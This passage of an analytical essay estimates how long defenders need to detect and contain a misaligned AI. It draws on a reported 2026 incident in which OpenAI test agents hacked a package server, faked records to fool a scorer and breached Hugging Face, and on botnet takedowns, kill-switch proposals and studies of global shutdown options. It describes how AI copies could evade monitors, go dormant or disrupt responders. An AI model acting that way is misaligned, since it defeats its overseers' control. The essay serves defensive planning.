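OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do without them. Customers' agents run with extra instructions and controls. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding these reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by more than 99 percent. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the test runs OpenAI checked.

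These results suggest that defenders would notice similar behaviour sooner in a product. They are less reassuring about an AI that its developer hasn't released, because every model goes through training and testing before release. But hacking is unusually easy to miss during a hacking test. An agent that attacked the same server while editing a spreadsheet might have looked suspicious straight away.

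The agents' indifference to human observers suggests the opposite. They worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. Whenever they explained why, they said it was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. They discussed their deceptions openly in their reasoning and ran so much traffic through the package server that it crashed.

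An AI that put the same effort into deceiving people would probably take longer to catch, and Cotra, in forecasting lasting hidden deployments, assumes that agents could easily stop being this careless. METR cannot rule out that it missed more sophisticated fakes, which are designed to be hard to detect. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI models that were often unreliable. The recorded times are therefore a poor guide to the longest a careful AI could stay hidden.

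### What newer monitoring might change

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor what models write in their reasoning before they act. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July, a little over two days after the agents first reached the internet. That would have cut the delay from eleven and a half days to about two.

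The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their cheating. But OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood and does not say how many false alarms the system raises in ordinary work. Monitors of this kind also depend on the AI revealing its plans.

An earlier alarm also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they did not. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. Under its new shutdown procedures, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This change is more useful for estimating detection time because staff no longer have to understand an alert fully before they respond.

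### Human intruders and a false police tip

Records of human hackers give a broader basis for an estimate. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, puts the median time intruders spent in a network before detection at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Although OpenAI's attackers were unusual, its delay of eleven and a half days was close to this median and so ordinary by the standards of corporate security.

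The median combines very different intruders. Criminals who want a ransom aim for immediate damage, which soon reveals them, while spies try to remain for as long as possible. An AI that wants to escape has more in common with the spies. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median to a group of attackers who stay hidden longer, often in network-edge devices that security tools do not normally cover. The figure also leaves out intruders nobody has found yet, so the true median is probably higher.

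A much smaller incident went unnoticed for longer. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

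The police had marked the tip as spam, so it caused no visible trouble to prompt an investigation. The two months include the time Anthropic took to report the tip, so Anthropic may have found it sooner. But the case shows how easily a single harmless-looking message can go unnoticed, and an escaping AI might need only a few such messages to rent a server.

### Turning the cases into a range

The table lists the measured times in order. The Hugging Face figure is an upper limit on detection time because it includes the time the company took to cut the agents off.

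| What defenders had to notice | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | First data taken, 11 July | Agents cut off, 13 July | 2.4 days |
| Administrator access at OpenAI | 26 June | Staff open a security incident, 5 July | 9 days |
| Renewed internet access at OpenAI | 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| A typical human intruder in 2025 | Entry | Detection | 14 days |
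| The false police tip | July | Detection and report | About 2 months |
| Messages between agents at OpenAI | 12 May | Alert, 19 July | 68 days |

The interval in the last row ends with the 19 July alert because the earlier warnings did not lead OpenAI to stop the agents from communicating. If the 27 June investigation counts as detection, the interval is 46 days.

A median can also give a rough range of detection times if we assume that defenders have the same chance of noticing an intruder each day. A median of 14 days then implies a chance of about 4.8 percent a day, and the probability that the intruder is still hidden after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/14). That probability is 71 percent after a week, 23 percent after 30 days and 5 percent after 60. Defenders would notice a tenth of intruders within about 2 days but would take about 47 days to notice nine-tenths of them.

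The real range probably extends higher, since some intruders hide much better than others. For an AI that acts quietly but takes no special care to deceive people, a reasonable estimate is 2 days to 10 weeks, with about two weeks in the middle. If its developer uses a system like OpenAI's to read its reasoning and staff follow the new rules, an hour to two days is more realistic.

Two weeks is a cautious starting estimate. An AI that deliberately hides from people could go unnoticed for far longer, and none of these cases sets an upper limit. Stuxnet went unnoticed for 17 months. Anyone who assumes that much time should explain how the AI knows what its developer monitors and how it avoids mistakes, since most of the agents' records at OpenAI were available to anyone who looked.

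### How an open disruption shortens detection

OpenAI's package server provides an unplanned comparison between quiet and disruptive behaviour. Agents had administrator access to it for eight days, and staff kept the test running even after an alert. Late on 4 July the server crashed. Staff trying to restore it found the unauthorised accounts and opened a security incident by the next evening. The crash led to this discovery, which the alert had not done in a week, because staff had to look closely at the server to repair it.

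The same effect would work against an AI that caused a blackout to gain time. If the disruption set off a search that raised the daily chance of discovery from 4.8 percent to 50 percent, the AI's chance of staying hidden for a week would fall from 71 percent to less than 1 percent. The 50 percent figure is invented, but even a 20 percent daily chance of discovery would lower the AI's chance of staying hidden to about 21 percent.

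The size of the effect depends on who has to search. If the AI disrupts its own developer, the people repairing the damage may also be able to switch it off, as with the package server. If it disrupts a power company, engineers will notice within minutes but may have no reason to suspect an AI. After Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI at first checked only whether it was a victim, and took another three days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. Developers may now check their own models sooner. Until there is evidence that they do, a scenario that begins with an attack on an outside company should allow hours for the victim to notice and up to about a week for the developer to trace the attack to its AI.

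## Judging whether known copies can be shut down in time

After defenders notice a misaligned AI, they need time to stop it. This containment time can be minutes if the AI runs on one company's machines and the staff are ready to switch them off. It can be weeks if the machines belong to someone who doesn't know about the AI or doesn't want to act, even when defenders know exactly where it is.

According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the research centre CSET, anyone ordering a shutdown has to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Finding this out can take much longer than the shutdown itself.

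### Shutdown measures in order of reach

The speeds in the table are rough judgements, because few organisations have published measurements.

| Measure | Who can order it | Speed once ordered | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a run | The developer's staff | Seconds to minutes | Other runs, stored weights and anything the AI has already sent out |
| Cancelling credentials | Whoever issued them | Minutes | Credentials that nobody has listed, and the AI itself, which keeps running |
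| Closing a cloud account | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Accounts under other names and copies with other hosts |
| Switching off a data centre from inside | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Weights on disk and copies elsewhere |
| Cutting a data centre's grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Days, if the generators have fuel | The same, plus a running AI until the fuel is gone |

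Under OpenAI's new procedures, responders should hear of suspicious activity within 30 minutes. Unless they can identify a false alarm within another 30, they should pause the run, which is one training job or test with all the agents in it. A run should therefore stop within about an hour. An AI could send less than half of a one-terabyte file in that hour at 1 gigabit per second, but all of it at 10 gigabits per second, so the rule works best alongside a cap on outgoing data.

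OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests company-wide, and to do so automatically if nobody answers an alert. Anthropic's monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert staff. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Anthropic as more focused on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Anthropic ran each of 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times. The monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time and missed half of them every time, and a one-hour rule doesn't help against an attack that sets off no alert.

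Stopping one run is much quicker than stopping all use of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI began stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face attack five and a half hours after the alert, and it blocked that test across the company the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July, they shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. Containment took hours for the first tests and ten days for the whole family, in a case where OpenAI controlled the machines and the agents made little effort to hide from people.

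Some of that delay happened because OpenAI widened its target from one test to a family of models, so a company that decided to stop everything at once should be faster. But OpenAI evidently had no complete list of where its models were running.

Stopping everything is also expensive, so managers may hesitate. In summer 2026, however, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to TechSpot. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the company's first pause in development over safety. An internal policy had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached the policy's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. The case suggests that a rule written in advance can make a company stop valuable work, though it is weak evidence of how fast the company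 could stop in an emergency.

Cancelling credentials means invalidating the AI's passwords, keys and access tokens. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But the agents had also stolen the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. Until staff replaced that key, anyone holding it could make new credentials as fast as staff cancelled old ones.

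The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But such a tool can only block credentials it has a record of.

A cloud company can close an account quickly once it is convinced it should. Convincing it may take longer, because an AI that pays its bills through a front company looks like any other customer. Investigators may also ask for a delay to save evidence. OpenAI's agents had stored files in someone else's account at an outside company, and OpenAI arranged to preserve those files as well as remove them.

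Cutting grid power is a slow way to shut down data centres, because they are built to keep running without it. In summer 2025, a substation fire left data centres in Virginia on backup power for several days, as Gottlieb recounts in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Disconnecting many sites at once to stop an AI could also threaten the stability of the grid. This happened in February 2025, when a power line malfunctioned and about 40 Virginia data centres switched to backup power at the same moment, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, and the sudden drop in demand put the grid at risk.

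Some new sites will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to rely mainly on their own power. To stop an AI at such a site, someone would have to switch off the machines from inside or cut off the fuel.

### Who can make an unwilling company act

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI fast enough. If companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Ordering internet companies to disconnect the site hosting the AI would not be much easier, because officials would have to reach every company that connects the site, and missing one could leave the AI online.

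Their example shows how a copy in a known place can be hard to stop. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which retrains it for commercial hacking and runs it on leased machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. The developer cannot pause the agent because it doesn't control the machines. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong, and the data centre's operator has no apparent reason to cut off a customer who pays on time.

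Legal obstacles matter most for a moderately dangerous AI like this one, since officials might quickly disregard them if the threat to civilisation were obvious. Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable AI could defeat the other measures by deceiving or coercing the people who would order them. It would need to know who those people were, and each attempt would give someone a chance to report it.

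California may create a clearer power to order AI shutdowns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024 but revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations would require companies to have verified shutdown procedures and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The power would apply when companies refuse to act (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*). None of this is law yet, and legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December. In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

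Three weeks before California's recommendations, Colgan and colleagues criticised existing proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The recommendations partly address this by requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. But a developer's shutdown procedure would not reach the agent in the example, because the developer doesn't run that agent.

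### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only while they held a valid licence. Defenders could stop an AI by refusing to renew the licences of the chips it was using, without entering the building that housed them or persuading its owner to shut them down.

According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says manufacturers would have to harden them against sophisticated tampering. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip. Even then, chips sold earlier would keep working without a licence for years, until they wore out.

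Shorter licences would reduce the containment time. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on different dates, a chip would run for 15 days on average after officials decided not to renew its licence. Daily licences would cut this to 12 hours, but honest users would lose the use of their chips whenever the licensing service failed for a day. An AI would have a reason to protect that service, since taking it offline would stop the AI's own chips too.

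Defenders would still have to know which chips to refuse licences, or else stop many innocent customers' chips. The scheme would also depend on keeping its signing key secret. OpenAI's agents stole a key with a similar function from the package server, so an AI might try to steal this one and issue its own licences.

### What happened when authorities removed botnets

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Botnets provide the best record of how long it takes to remove unwanted software from other people's machines.

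| Botnet | Infected machines | What defenders did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | About 9 million in January 2009, by one estimate | From February 2009, an industry group took over the web addresses it used to receive orders | Nearly a million machines were still infected six years later |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million | In June 2014, authorities redirected the machines to a server they controlled | Infections fell by 31 percent in about six weeks |
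| Emotet | 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Police seized its servers in January 2021 and had it delete itself on 25 April | It returned that November and had about 130,000 machines by March 2022 |
| DanaBot | More than 300,000 | Authorities seized its servers in May 2025 | A new version appeared that November |

Defenders usually took control of a botnet much faster than they cleaned the infected machines. The US Justice Department reported that by 11 July 2014, the criminals behind GameOver Zeus had lost control of all or nearly all the active machines it had infected. More than two thirds of the infections remained, but they were much less dangerous because the criminals could no longer send commands to those machines.

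Conficker lasted so long because its victims had little reason to act. When the worm appeared in November 2008, Microsoft had already released a fix for the weakness it exploited. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that national clean-up centres had no visible effect, and that infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. The criminals had abandoned the botnet by then, so some internet providers may not have thought removing the infections was worth the trouble.

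Emotet shows that even successful removal may not last. Police used the botnet's own update system to send out a file that deleted it, so they didn't have to contact the owner of each infected computer. But another botnet, TrickBot, was still running on many computers, and its operators used it to install Emotet again.

Courts can authorise this kind of removal, but it can take months. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had deleted PlugX, malware used by Chinese state-backed hackers, from about 4,200 American computers under a series of warrants, the first of which dated from August 2024.

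### How a large AI differs from a botnet

A large model's need for hardware helps defenders. The Conficker worm ran unnoticed on home computers, but each copy of a one-terabyte model needs two servers with eight H100 chips each, and the servers' owner would probably notice the unauthorized use. A hundred copies would need 1,600 chips, which might be spread across a few dozen professional hosts. Defenders could telephone all of those hosts in a day, which would be impossible with the owners of a million home computers.

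Very large sites are also hard to move. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that software can be copied and chips smuggled, but a deployment drawing hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, substations and permits. This is a good argument about an AI that needs to run millions of copies, but a weaker one about an AI that only wants to survive, since the chips for a single copy would fit in an ordinary server room. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

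However, botnets are easier to stop than an AI because they depend on orders from their servers. If defenders take over those servers, the infected machines wait for instructions, but a copy of an AI can make its own plans after losing contact with the other copies. Police were also able to delete Emotet through its update system because the software accepted any update in the right format. An AI might notice the attempt and start a copy elsewhere before defenders could delete it.

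Botnets can also indicate whether defenders would remove copies faster than an AI started new ones. GameOver Zeus infections fell by roughly a quarter a month. In the earlier example of an AI that rents its chips, removing copies at that rate would stop their number from growing if each copy earned $40,000 a month, but not if each earned $64,000. Professional hosts would probably act faster than home users if they knew which customer was the AI. An AI that could work with models small enough for home devices would avoid the disadvantages of large hardware and still have the advantage of making its own plans.

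### How a shutdown plan can fail

A plan to shut down an AI within an hour can fail if the person who receives the alert lacks the authority to act on it. Suppose an alert arrives at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The engineer on duty is allowed to end a test, but the AI is running in a service that thousands of companies pay for, and only an executive can authorize switching that off. If the executive answers at 8 a.m., containment takes at least six hours, however fast the switch works. OpenAI says it will now specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve restarting them. Stix and colleagues likewise want governments to have emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

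Restoring systems from a backup can also restore an intruder's access. Human intruders go unnoticed for a median of 14 days. If an AI went unnoticed that long at a company that backs up its systems every night, the last two weeks of backups may all contain the AI's accounts and hidden programs. Staff would have to restore an older copy and lose two weeks of work, and that copy would still have the weakness the AI first used. Rebuilding the systems is safer but not certain to work. OpenAI put a rebuilt package server online early on 6 July 2026 with the known weaknesses blocked, and less than two days later agents got onto the internet through a different weakness.

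The AI can also come back if someone loads its stored weights. After the incident, OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, deleted the copies it had kept elsewhere for research, and began changing the encryption keys.

A disruption may also cut the responders' own communications. If the alert, the approval and the shutdown order all depend on the company's network, a failure like Facebook's in 2021 could block all three. Colgan and colleagues add that an AI might compromise the computers that would carry out the order. Staff can reduce these risks by keeping a separate telephone system and authorising someone at the data centre to switch off the machines without waiting for headquarters.

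The automatic stop that OpenAI is developing would help here too, because a run would end if nobody answered the alert. An AI that cut off the responders' phones would then cause its own shutdown, unless it had also disabled the alert or the system that acts on it.

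## Judging whether copies spread worldwide can be stopped

A shutdown order works only on machines that somebody has found. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that relying on an off switch means assuming people can recognise the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. If a misaligned AI has copies in dozens of countries and defenders have located only some of them, they may have to disrupt everything that an undiscovered copy might be using, which could harm people more than the AI would.

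In November 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three options for fighting an AI that had spread worldwide or was about to: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and another AI built to fight it. He chose these because each might reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry it out quickly and alone. Vermeer told Vox that when people discuss such scenarios, they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities."

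### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse causes voltage surges in wires and antennas below, which can destroy attached electronics. At the pulse's peak, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts.

One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but its electromagnetic field exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Larger warheads would barely help, because the peak strength levels off. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long that takes.

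Vermeer thinks the plan could work only under four assumptions:

- The pulses damage enough of the AI's hardware. Buildings weaken them, and a windowless one with metal siding reduces the field tenfold. Large computing facilities may have especially good shielding, and nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads and missiles.
- The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting it. An AI with shielded robots or backups might recover faster than a country without a power grid.
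- Other nuclear powers do not retaliate, even though the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If defenders know which sites to hit, they can cut the power there instead.

### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to multiply and coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

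One way to try to stop the copies is to keep networks from finding routes to each other. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew the routes they announce, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up new routes through systems it controls.

Another option is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer finds this option more practical. Most lookups would start failing after about a day, because other servers keep temporary copies of the records. Even then, an AI could do without lookups if it had saved the numerical addresses it needed.

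The last option is to disconnect the physical network, which has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private links would still carry some traffic, and Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect everything in time.

A slower internet would hinder copying much more than coordination. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte of weights takes more than nine days to send, but a page of instructions takes a few thousandths of a second. None of the three methods would delete any copies, so defenders would still have to find them, and they would have to organise the search without the internet.

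### AI built to fight the escaped AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would spread to the same machines as the AI and use up their computing power on pointless calculations. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the AI's copies and delete them.

An AI built to hunt down an escaped AI might need as much independence as its target, and people could then lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it safe might also cause it to lose to the escaped AI. But defenders could give it whole data centres to run on, while the escaped AI would have to find chips wherever it could. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative.

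AI systems that hunt down copies are somewhat less speculative now, because AI agents broke into the Zero Energy test network without human help, as a hunter would have to do. The test did not show that a hunter could recognise a disguised copy or stay under control while it broke into other people's computers around the world.

Vermeer suggests using a hunter first, then internet restrictions to keep the surviving copies from regrouping, and pulses only as a last resort. The hunter comes first because it would need the internet to reach its targets.

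### Gruetzemacher's three classes of response

Gruetzemacher, who was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, published a broader plan in May 2026. Defenders contain the AI by taking away the five things it depends on, which are, roughly from the least to the most harmful for people to lose, data centres, networks, robots, production and power. The plan has three classes of response:

- Class 0 covers closer monitoring and targeted measures, up to shutting down a single data centre.
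- Class 1 covers shutting down groups of data centres or whole cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots.
- Class 2 covers shutting down power and production across a wide area. This would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

Gruetzemacher's rule is to use a class of response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. Defenders would probably have to go straight from dealing with one data centre to dealing with a great many, because an AI that has spread beyond its first site is unlikely to have stopped at two or three.

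The plan also distinguishes hostile AI from accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow. Automatic cut-outs, like the trading halts stock exchanges use when prices plunge, suit accidents because operators can reset them quickly. Against a hostile AI, defenders should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Dormant copies of an AI could restart. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a small program that scans the news. When the program detects reports that restrictions are ending, it restarts the AI, which now has information about why its first attempt failed.

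It is hard to know when this danger has passed, because a dormant copy shows no activity, just like a deleted one. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the plan, and acknowledges that the plan does not discuss international coordination, which any response to copies in many countries would need. The plan is therefore more useful for choosing a response than for deciding when to end it.

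### What officials wanted to know in RAND's exercise

The RAND exercises about an open attack by AI agents show how governments might handle these choices. Smith and colleagues ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Across the groups, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former American officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had only one official, while all 11 people in the last group were officials.

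The fictional cyberattack hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and other countries reported similar attacks. In the second half, the players learned that AI agents were responsible, had spread worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

Identifying the attacker became the players' main concern because they could not mobilise against China and ask for its help against an AI at the same time. They saw a Chinese attack as an act of war that would require them to prepare to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition.

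The players still did not know what to do once they had the answer. They had no list of the most vulnerable systems, and they doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, many of which might come from foreign companies. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet services they would use to coordinate. All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise found that governments lack a common framework for analysing and responding to such events.

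### Denying the AI large-scale compute

Defenders may not need to find every copy. Gruetzemacher thinks society could begin to recover while a contained AI still survived, though recovery would be harder. Defenders could aim for similar containment by denying every copy access to large amounts of compute. The AI might remain entrenched on a small scale, but it would struggle to grow strong enough to dominate.

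*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post, explains why it could be possible to stop copies that have spread worldwide. An escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and these tasks interfere with each other. For example, improving itself with a large training run would make the AI easier to find.

Suppose that training a more capable successor takes 10²⁶ operations and that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A hundred hidden copies with 16 chips each would need about five years to train one, even if they used all 1,600 chips for nothing else. In practice they would need longer, because scattered chips would not work together as well as chips in one building. A company with 100,000 chips could finish in about a month.

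Keeping the AI small would require cloud companies to check who was renting large numbers of chips, and governments to track where chips were sold and shipped. These checks would limit how large the AI could grow in any one place and help a hunter AI keep its advantage in compute, but they would not catch a single copy on 16 chips in an ordinary office building.

This approach has several weaknesses:

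- A wealthy human partner could buy chips openly for the AI. The forum post argues that an AI with a billionaire ally would have an advantage over one in hiding.
- A country that let anyone rent chips without questions would undo much of the effort.
- The limit would weaken as AI became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, 1,600 chips could do in three years what takes 12,800 today.
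- A few copies could still do serious damage, for instance by hacking hospitals.

Denying compute therefore works better against the threat of dominance than against the threat of harm. It also does little against an AI that already has what it needs, such as control of many robots.

### How fast each measure works, and whom it hurts

The times in the table start when someone with the necessary authority decides to act. They are rough judgements, apart from Vermeer's estimate of a day for the root servers.

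| Measure | Time to work | Effect on scattered copies | Who probably loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating or switching off known data centres | Hours | Stops the copies there | The AI |
| Denying large-scale compute | Days at cloud companies, months or longer for privately owned chips | Keeps the surviving copies small | The AI |
| Releasing a hunter AI | Days to weeks if one is ready | Might delete copies that nobody has located | The AI, if people keep control of the hunter |
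| Withdrawing internet routes | Hours, once the backbone companies agree | Hinders communication, but the copies keep running | People |
| Shutting down the root servers | About a day | Little, if the copies have saved addresses | People |
| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Days to weeks | Slows copying more than coordination | People |
| Cutting power across a wide area | Immediate for most homes, days for data centres with generators | Stops copies that run out of power, but leaves stored weights intact | People |
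| Electromagnetic pulses | Seconds for each pulse, unknown for a whole campaign | Uncertain because of shielding | People |

Most measures that work without knowing where the copies are would hurt people more than the AI. Hunter AI and denial of compute might be exceptions, but neither would be fast unless governments and companies had prepared. Agreeing on a measure could also take longer than carrying it out. Vermeer concludes that countries that had planned together could respond with many quick local actions, which he thinks would work better than one country acting alone globally.

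### Hardening infrastructure in advance

Governments and companies could also make power stations, communications and weapons harder for any AI to seize. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent AI must obey the limits of physics, mathematics and computation, so engineers can base such defences on those limits without having to outthink it.

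Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the example of a secret message that an AI tries to intercept. As they assume a more capable AI, the defenders add protections, such as storing keys offline and blocking radio signals. The last protection is a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot decrypt the message without the key. It could still try to persuade someone to hand the key over, but it might fail, and the person might report it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect such defences to slow an AI down and make it easier to detect, which would give people time to respond, but they do not promise perfect protection.

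*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their work, replies that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet reached computers with no internet connection, and attackers can trick people into giving away keys. Security upgrades may take years, while AI could improve much faster. There is also far too much to protect, including weapons, food, water and cars, and an AI might invent an attack that nobody has prepared for. Few leaders are worried enough to pay for the work. The commentary still favours trying, because hardening would protect against any dangerous AI, including one that criminals deliberately released.

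Stuxnet is good evidence that isolation can fail, but its makers needed years to get past it. It therefore weakens the claim that defences can protect perfectly more than the claim that they can delay an attacker. The objection that an AI could trick people is stronger. Suppose three people must approve an action and an AI has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of them. Its chance of fooling all three is 0.1 percent if their judgements are independent, but close to 10 percent if the same lie would convince everyone. Extra approvals help most when the people have different information and check it separately.

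Nobody can protect everything, so it makes sense to first protect whatever an AI could use to make itself impossible to remove. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots with a hardware check that stops them working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Power systems should also keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. Such measures would be especially useful against an AI that waited for people to build its robots, since seizing the robots would not be enough to keep them running.

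Gruetzemacher also wants countries to secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity so that leaders would dare to order a drastic shutdown. An AI that expected such a shutdown might not attempt a takeover. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence would work on an uncontrolled AI, which may not weigh threats as people do. Stored food would still keep people alive during a shutdown, even if it didn't deter the AI. The paper also recommends preparing dedicated teams and placing resources in advance, and warns that developers now train AI on public discussions of how to counter it. Some details of a response plan may therefore need to stay secret.

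The shortage of political will may be easier to overcome for some measures than others. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become routine, so countries and companies that recover well from them will keep more of the benefits of AI. Hospitals and power companies would then have a reason to pay for backups and manual controls even if no AI attempts a takeover. Robot makers would have much less reason to add hardware that can disable their products, so governments would probably have to require it.

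## Comparing time needed with time available in worked scenarios

A misaligned AI can reach a goal only if the time it needs, *T*, is shorter than its window, *W*. The window is a sum:

*W* = *D* + *Q* + *C* + *B*

- *D* is the detection time.
- *Q* is the decision time, meaning how long people take to order a stop once they understand what the AI is doing.
- *C* is the containment time, counted here from that order.
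- *B* is any delay that a disruption causes the people responding.

Decision time is a separate term because it can be long even when every system works. In the Hugging Face case, agents left their first message on the package server on 12 May 2026. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the messages around 26 May, but security responders did not trace the activity until 27 June, 46 days after the first message, and they let the test continue. Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, 22 days later. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July and shut down the last related version on 29 July, ten days after the first order to stop. The window was 46 + 22 + 10 = 78 days, even though nobody had attacked the responders. Treating the first sighting as detection would move about a month from detection time to decision time without changing the total. The count also ignores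 a short break in early July, when staff rebuilt the server.

### How an open disruption changes the sum

An open disruption slows the response, which increases the response time *B*, but it also makes people look for a cause, which reduces the time to detection *D*. If the AI relies on whatever it disrupts, the time it needs, *T*, also increases. The disruption helps the AI only if it increases *B* by more than the combined decrease in *D* and increase in *T*.

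A search that raised the daily chance of discovery to 20 percent would cut the median detection time from 14 days to about 3, and one that raised it to 50 percent would cut it to 1 day. To make up for the time the AI lost, the disruption would have to delay the responders by about 11 days in the first case and 13 in the second. By comparison, Facebook's 2021 outage hampered its engineers for about six hours.

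The calculation changes once staff have noticed the AI, because it has no secrecy left to lose. Suppose a transfer needs two more hours and staff will pause the run in one. An outage that starts just before the pause and locks staff out for 90 minutes would give the transfer time to finish, provided the AI's own connection stays up. The AI would have to prepare this attack before the alarm, which gives staff another chance to detect it. Even so, a disruption makes more sense as a last resort against a few people than as a first step against a whole country.

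### Inputs for three scenarios

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
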